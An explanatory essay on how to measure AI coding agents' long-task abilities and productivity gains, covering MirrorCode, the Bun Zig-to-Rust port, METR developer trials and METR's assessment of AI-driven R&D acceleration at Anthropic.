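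Across all 25 programs, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of its tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. These are launch results from June 2026, and newer models have come out since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the large tasks, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a 61,000-line program. The two accounts may define "large" or "solved" differently.

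The original programs are all open source, so the models may also have seen them in training. Agents rebuilt some programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others that the models had apparently memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results but may have helped.

MirrorCode is better evidence than the Bun port about single long tasks. Sumner's estimate of 36 work months for the port is about four hours for each of the 1,448 files, so much of the work consisted of short tasks, plus making the files fit together. In MirrorCode, an agent rebuilding gotree has to devise the structure of the whole program.

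Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 453* that Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt gotree in April. METR put that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, while the low end of the human estimate for gotree is 80 hours. One success is consistent with METR's figure, because a logistic curve with Opus 4.5's slope gives about a 25% chance of success on an 80-hour task. It also fits the idea that agents can do much longer tasks when the specification is exact.

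### Turning finished code into human months

The human times for Bun and gotree are guesses. Epoch AI and METR wrote "We guess" when they first published the gotree range of about half a work month to four work months in April. Carlini gives no figure in months for the compiler and says only that it cost a fraction of what writing it himself would have cost.

Another method is to divide the lines of code by the number that a programmer writes in a day. A third is to look up how long the original project took. For Bun, the answer depends heavily on the method:

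| Method | Basis | Work months |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's guess | Three engineers for a year | 36 |
| Lines of Zig | 1,000 lines a day (assumed) | 26 |
| Lines of Zig | 200 lines a day (assumed) | 128 |
| Lines of Zig | 50 lines a day (assumed) | 513 |
| Lines added in the port (1,009,272) | 200 lines a day (assumed) | 242 |
| History of the first version | Sumner alone for a year | 12 |
| History of the whole project | Five years, with five engineers on average (assumed) | 300 |

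The highest answer is more than 40 times the lowest. Sumner's guess implies that each engineer would translate about 710 lines a day. That would be very fast for new software, but someone translating finished code doesn't have to design it. A rate of 50 lines a day might suit a new program, where the work includes design and debugging, but it would greatly overstate the work in a port.

Padding also inflates line counts. Carlini found that AI-written code often repeats existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

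Bun's first five years are too high an estimate of the work in the port, because they included deciding what Bun should do and how its parts should work, and the port repeated little of that. The first year alone is too low, because Bun grew a lot afterwards.

Sumner's guess is probably the best of these estimates. He knew the code, and he had started Bun by translating part of another program by hand. But he published the guess after the port had succeeded, and his employer sells the model he used.

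The guess may also be for a different product from the one the agents produced. In a forum discussion of Kelley's essay, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one commenter argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the normal style of Rust. The port instead follows the structure of the Zig code, and Sumner's team plans to rework it gradually. If the three engineers' year would have included that rework, the comparison makes the agents look faster than they were.

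AI models can also estimate the human time. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. For the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If Sumner's 36 months were in the middle of a range that wide, it would run from about 23 to 57 months. Epoch AI told the models not to rely on line counts, because renaming something across 500 lines can be quick, while a subtle 60-line change can take a day.

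Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. Sumner, for example, says his team would never have rewritten Bun without AI. The port may therefore fairly be described as "36 months of work" even though it didn't save anyone 36 months.

### Work that a program can check

In all of these projects, programs checked the agents' work, so people didn't have to find every mistake. Sumner told his agents not to run the Rust compiler while they were writing the code. Afterward, they worked through the compiler's errors and then the failing tests. The agents in MirrorCode could run their code against the visible tests as often as they liked.

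Carlini's agents got stuck when the check could not separate one fault from another. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could fix a different failure. The Linux kernel was one huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of the files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in those files, so each agent could look for a different bug. This let the agents make progress again with the same model.

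Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose argument Clark summarises, thinks this is why agents do so well on some very long software tasks. An agent can make a bad decision without ruining the project if a test suite soon exposes the mistake. Greenblatt tentatively believes that AI can already do some such tasks that would take people months or even years. The argument for splitting up long projects also depends on such checks.

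Many of the remaining defects were in things the tests covered poorly. Most of Bun's regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One such line worked in the debugging version but disappeared from the version that users get. Expert reviewers have also found that AI-written code can pass its tests without being good.

Agents can fail at a task even when the result can be checked exactly. The agents' compiler couldn't handle one stage of starting Linux, where the code had to fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60, and the agents never got it under the limit.

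### Failed attempts

People seldom publish accounts of large AI projects that failed. The Bun rewrite could easily have been one of those failures. On 9 May, when 99.8% of the tests were passing, Sumner said there was a "very high chance" he would throw all the code away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. If he had, he would have been less likely to write a long account of the rewrite.

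Published successes can look the same whether agents usually succeed or usually fail. If 20 teams each try a project with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. Anthropic reports that its developers used Claude to move ten code packages to new languages within a month, and describes two of the projects in detail, including Bun. Those ten successes would be remarkable if there were 11 attempts, but if there were 100, they would mean that such projects usually fail.

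Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier Claude models too, and he is more open than most about their failures. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These earlier results make his success with Opus 4.6 better evidence of progress than it would be alone.

MirrorCode largely avoids selective reporting by running every model on a fixed set of programs and counting the failures. Its results also show how much the choice of runs matters. At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs (68%), but the best model solved only 56% of its tasks.

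The choice of programs matters too. Agents in Mercor's *ProgramBench* must also rebuild programs from the outside, and its 100 tasks include very large programs such as the video software FFmpeg. The highest score on its leaderboard is 4.3%. The two tests differ in more than program size, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of what agents can rebuild, depending on which one it was.

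### What a fair test would record

The testers would choose the projects before any agent had attempted them and publish every result, including the attempts they gave up on. For each project, they would list the source code, tests and documentation that existed at the start. They would record the cost of every run, including failed ones, and all the hours people spent on preparation and supervision. They should also say how well those people knew the project, since someone unfamiliar with Bun might have missed problems that Sumner noticed.

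To measure the human time, they could ask people to do a sample of the work. Engineers could have translated 15 of Bun's 1,448 files, chosen at random, which would have taken about 60 hours if Sumner's guess is right. This would leave out the work of fitting the files together but replace an assumed number of lines per day with a measured one. Other engineers, with no stake in the result, could estimate the time for the rest of the work before the agents begin.

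The testers would also decide in advance what counts as success, ask outside experts to review random parts of the code, and keep counting defects through several months of real use. Bun passed its whole test suite despite the limit on file names, which became a problem only when people used Bun on large projects.

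## Whether faster tasks lead to more output

Jarred Sumner's agents translated Bun in 11 days instead of an estimated year, but about two months later the result was still publicly available only as a preview. Somebody had to choose the project, watch the agents, try the new version in real use and release it. If people still do these steps at the old pace, agents that finish months of work in days will raise a company's output by much less than they speed up that work.

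### The steps that stay slow

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a job go *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up for the whole job is therefore:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it can run on many processors at once. If 60% of the work goes ten times faster, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times faster. Making the AI faster still would hardly help:

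| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

A twelve-month software project might consist of nine months of coding and three months of talking to customers, making decisions and getting approval. If agents did all the coding in two weeks, someone could truthfully report that they had done nine months of work 18 times faster than people. But the whole project would take three and a half months instead of twelve, so the customer would get the software 3.4 times faster.

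The formula leaves out the extra work that comes with using AI. People have to write more exact instructions, check the results, correct them and fit the pieces together. If this extra work takes a tenth as long as the original job, the speed-up in the 60% example falls from 2.2 to 1.8. If it takes more than about half as long, the whole job takes longer than it would without AI.

A team with many jobs in progress can face an even tighter limit. Suppose its members write ten changes to a program each day and can review twelve. If they start writing four times faster, they will finish only two more changes a day, and unreviewed code will pile up. The limit isn't permanent, because they could move people from writing to reviewing or let agents do some of the reviewing. But reorganising a team takes time, and a company may be unwilling to drop some checks.

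### METR's trials with developers

METR's 2025 randomised trial found that AI slowed developers down. The 16 developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them.

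This result is consistent with METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, but that was measured by how long tasks take contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on small jobs in one of METR's own repositories. A job that took these developers two hours might have taken an outsider more than a day. The developers also had little to gain from an assistant that had less information about their projects than they did.

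METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR says the true speed-up was probably larger because some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. For example, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% overall. If she keeps three of the five AI-friendly tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will show a saving of only 14%.

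Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three agents each work for an hour at the same time, the developer finishes three tasks in an hour, but a trial that timed each task separately would record three hours. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and has been looking into alternatives, such as having a program analyse records of what coding agents did.

METR concludes that the newer models sped developers up meaningfully. That seems right, since the selection problem would make the measured speedup too small, but the trial can't establish the speedup's actual size. The trial also predates the agents behind the latest forecasts, and it measured time per task rather than how much more the projects released.

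### From code to releases and users

Company records can show what happened after the coding. In July 2026, He et al. reported that merged work had about doubled at one firm. Merged work consists of changes that the firm added to its main code, so it is a better sign of output than the amount of code that agents wrote. But developers can divide the same work into more changes, and the firm may merge features that no customer uses. Results from one firm also can't show what is typical.

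A September 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula would give about the same drop, from 180% to 30%, if coding were 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough because 180% is the highest figure reported for coding activity, and developers may have used some of the extra code to make each release bigger or better instead of releasing more often.

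The downloads are harder to interpret. AI doesn't give people more time to try new software. If developers publish 30% more releases and people download as much as before, the average release gets 23% fewer downloads. The extra releases could still be useful to people who already have the software, and a new program may take a year or more to attract users. But a company that sells software would probably want to see more customers before saying its output had risen.

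### METR's study of Anthropic

AI research is the field where faster tasks are most likely to lead to more output. Much of the work is programming, researchers at AI companies can use models that nobody outside their company has, and anyone can score the finished product on tests. The companies also have good reason to remove whatever slows their researchers down.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team also had data on unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers, lines of code and employees' estimates of how much AI helped them.

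Their main measurement is that Anthropic's index scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Their overall judgment is more cautious. They think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

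Infobae reports that METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to a more normal pace would look like acceleration. The best models already pass much of what the index tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

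### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He agrees with many of the conclusions and says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

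His reasons are plausible, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's contribution. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access was still worth having. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

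The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial next to the uncertainty in either number, but "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds as if Anthropic was safely below a limit. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

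### Twelve times as productive but twice as fast

Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Infobae describes the figure as "up to" 12 times, not as an average. A few months earlier, the employees had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

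Both figures could be accurate. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours deciding what to try and discussing the results. AI now makes her coding 23 times faster but doesn't help with the rest. If she keeps the same timetable, she produces code that would once have taken 460 hours and does her usual 20 hours of other work. Without AI, that week's output would have taken her 480 hours, 12 times as long as the 40 she worked.

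But if every experiment needs both kinds of work in the old proportions, most of her new code is useless until she has decided what to do with it. Even if she spent all the time she saved on deciding and discussing, she would complete experiments only 1.9 times as fast. This figure comes from the bottleneck formula, with half the work going 23 times faster. The numbers in this example are invented, but something similar would happen to anyone who used AI to do a lot more of whatever work it sped up.

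Experiments also need computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, including work done by AI, and *C* is R&D compute, the computing power used to test ideas. If *C* stays the same, 12 times as much labour makes progress 3.9 times as fast. To make progress twice as fast, Anthropic would need the equivalent of 3.5 times as much labour. So a shortage of computing power could explain much, but not all, of the difference between 12 and two.

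Some of the rest is probably exaggeration. The 12 comes partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and METR treats these as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the question. It also cited its own research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

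Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had reduced their time to 80% of what it would have been, when it had increased it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's figure from 12 to eight. In Greenblatt's model, eight times as much labour would still make progress about three times as fast, so either Anthropic's staff overestimated by more than those developers did, or the company must have other bottlenecks.

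The figure of 12 also depends on whom the poll counts. It describes people using the best internal model, who may work in teams where the model helps most. If one team speeds up a lot and the next team in the process doesn't, the average of their answers will exceed the company's overall speed-up.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In it, Greenblatt proposes a stricter test, which asks whether the company would be just as happy with no AI help if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour. That would speed up meetings and thinking as well as coding, and Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI helped that much. METR's results could be right without a gain that large. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times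 as fast, as METR's central figures imply, Greenblatt's formula gives a 2.6-fold increase in labour.

Greenblatt did underestimate the overall pace, though. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Code shipped per engineer

Anthropic also reports how much code each of its engineers ships. Unlike a poll, this count doesn't depend on how productive people feel. But code is what agents produce most easily, and the count would go up even if the extra code did nothing useful.

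The Bun port shows that lines of code can be a very poor measure of output. At 200 lines a day, one programmer would need about 20 years to write the lines it added. Users got a more reliable version of the same program, which is valuable, but they didn't get anything close to 20 years' worth of new features.

Carlini gave one of his agents the job of merging duplicate functions. This improves a program but leaves it with fewer lines, so a count of code shipped could record it as lost output. Extra code also takes work to maintain, and that work comes long after a company has reported its quarterly figure.

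Counting merged changes instead of lines would remove some of the padding, but developers can still raise the count by making each change smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that releases rose much less than coding activity, so several times as much code per engineer does not necessarily mean several times as much software, let alone several times as much research progress.

### What else could have made Anthropic faster

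Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, AI may not be the main reason. The economists Imas and Garicano point instead to spending and other inputs. A company that hires more researchers and buys more computing power should progress faster even if each researcher gets no more done. METR's confident statement about training compute rules out only one of these inputs.

Tadepalli argues that if AI helps researchers come up with and code more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to run them. In Greenblatt's model, if research labour and R&D compute both rose by a factor of 1.9, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it only 1.42 times as fast, which is less than half of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of the increase below 50%, compared with METR's 80%, and says that this doesn't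 depend on the exact formula.

His argument relies more on Anthropic's incentives than on published data about its R&D compute. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI also indirectly caused some of the speed-up that came from compute. Separating the effect of compute from that of researchers' use of AI still matters for policy, because a government could limit the first much more easily than the second. Tadepalli favours limits on R&D compute.

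Another possibility is that Anthropic caught up late with a change in training methods. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger points out that the acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 was OpenAI's, whose ECI scores began rising about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled.

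Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, since agents weren't good enough yet. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. nostalgebraist asks why the same kind of training, arriving a year later, couldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. That explanation would fit METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI is the main cause now, but the evidence for that guess is mostly redacted.

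These explanations lead to different expectations. If Anthropic got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, its models should keep improving at about the present rate. If extra spending is the cause, the pace should rise and fall with the company's budget. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep increasing as the assistants get better, until something else limits it.

So far there is only slight evidence of continued acceleration. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's rose to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, but that increase is well within the margin of error. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks.
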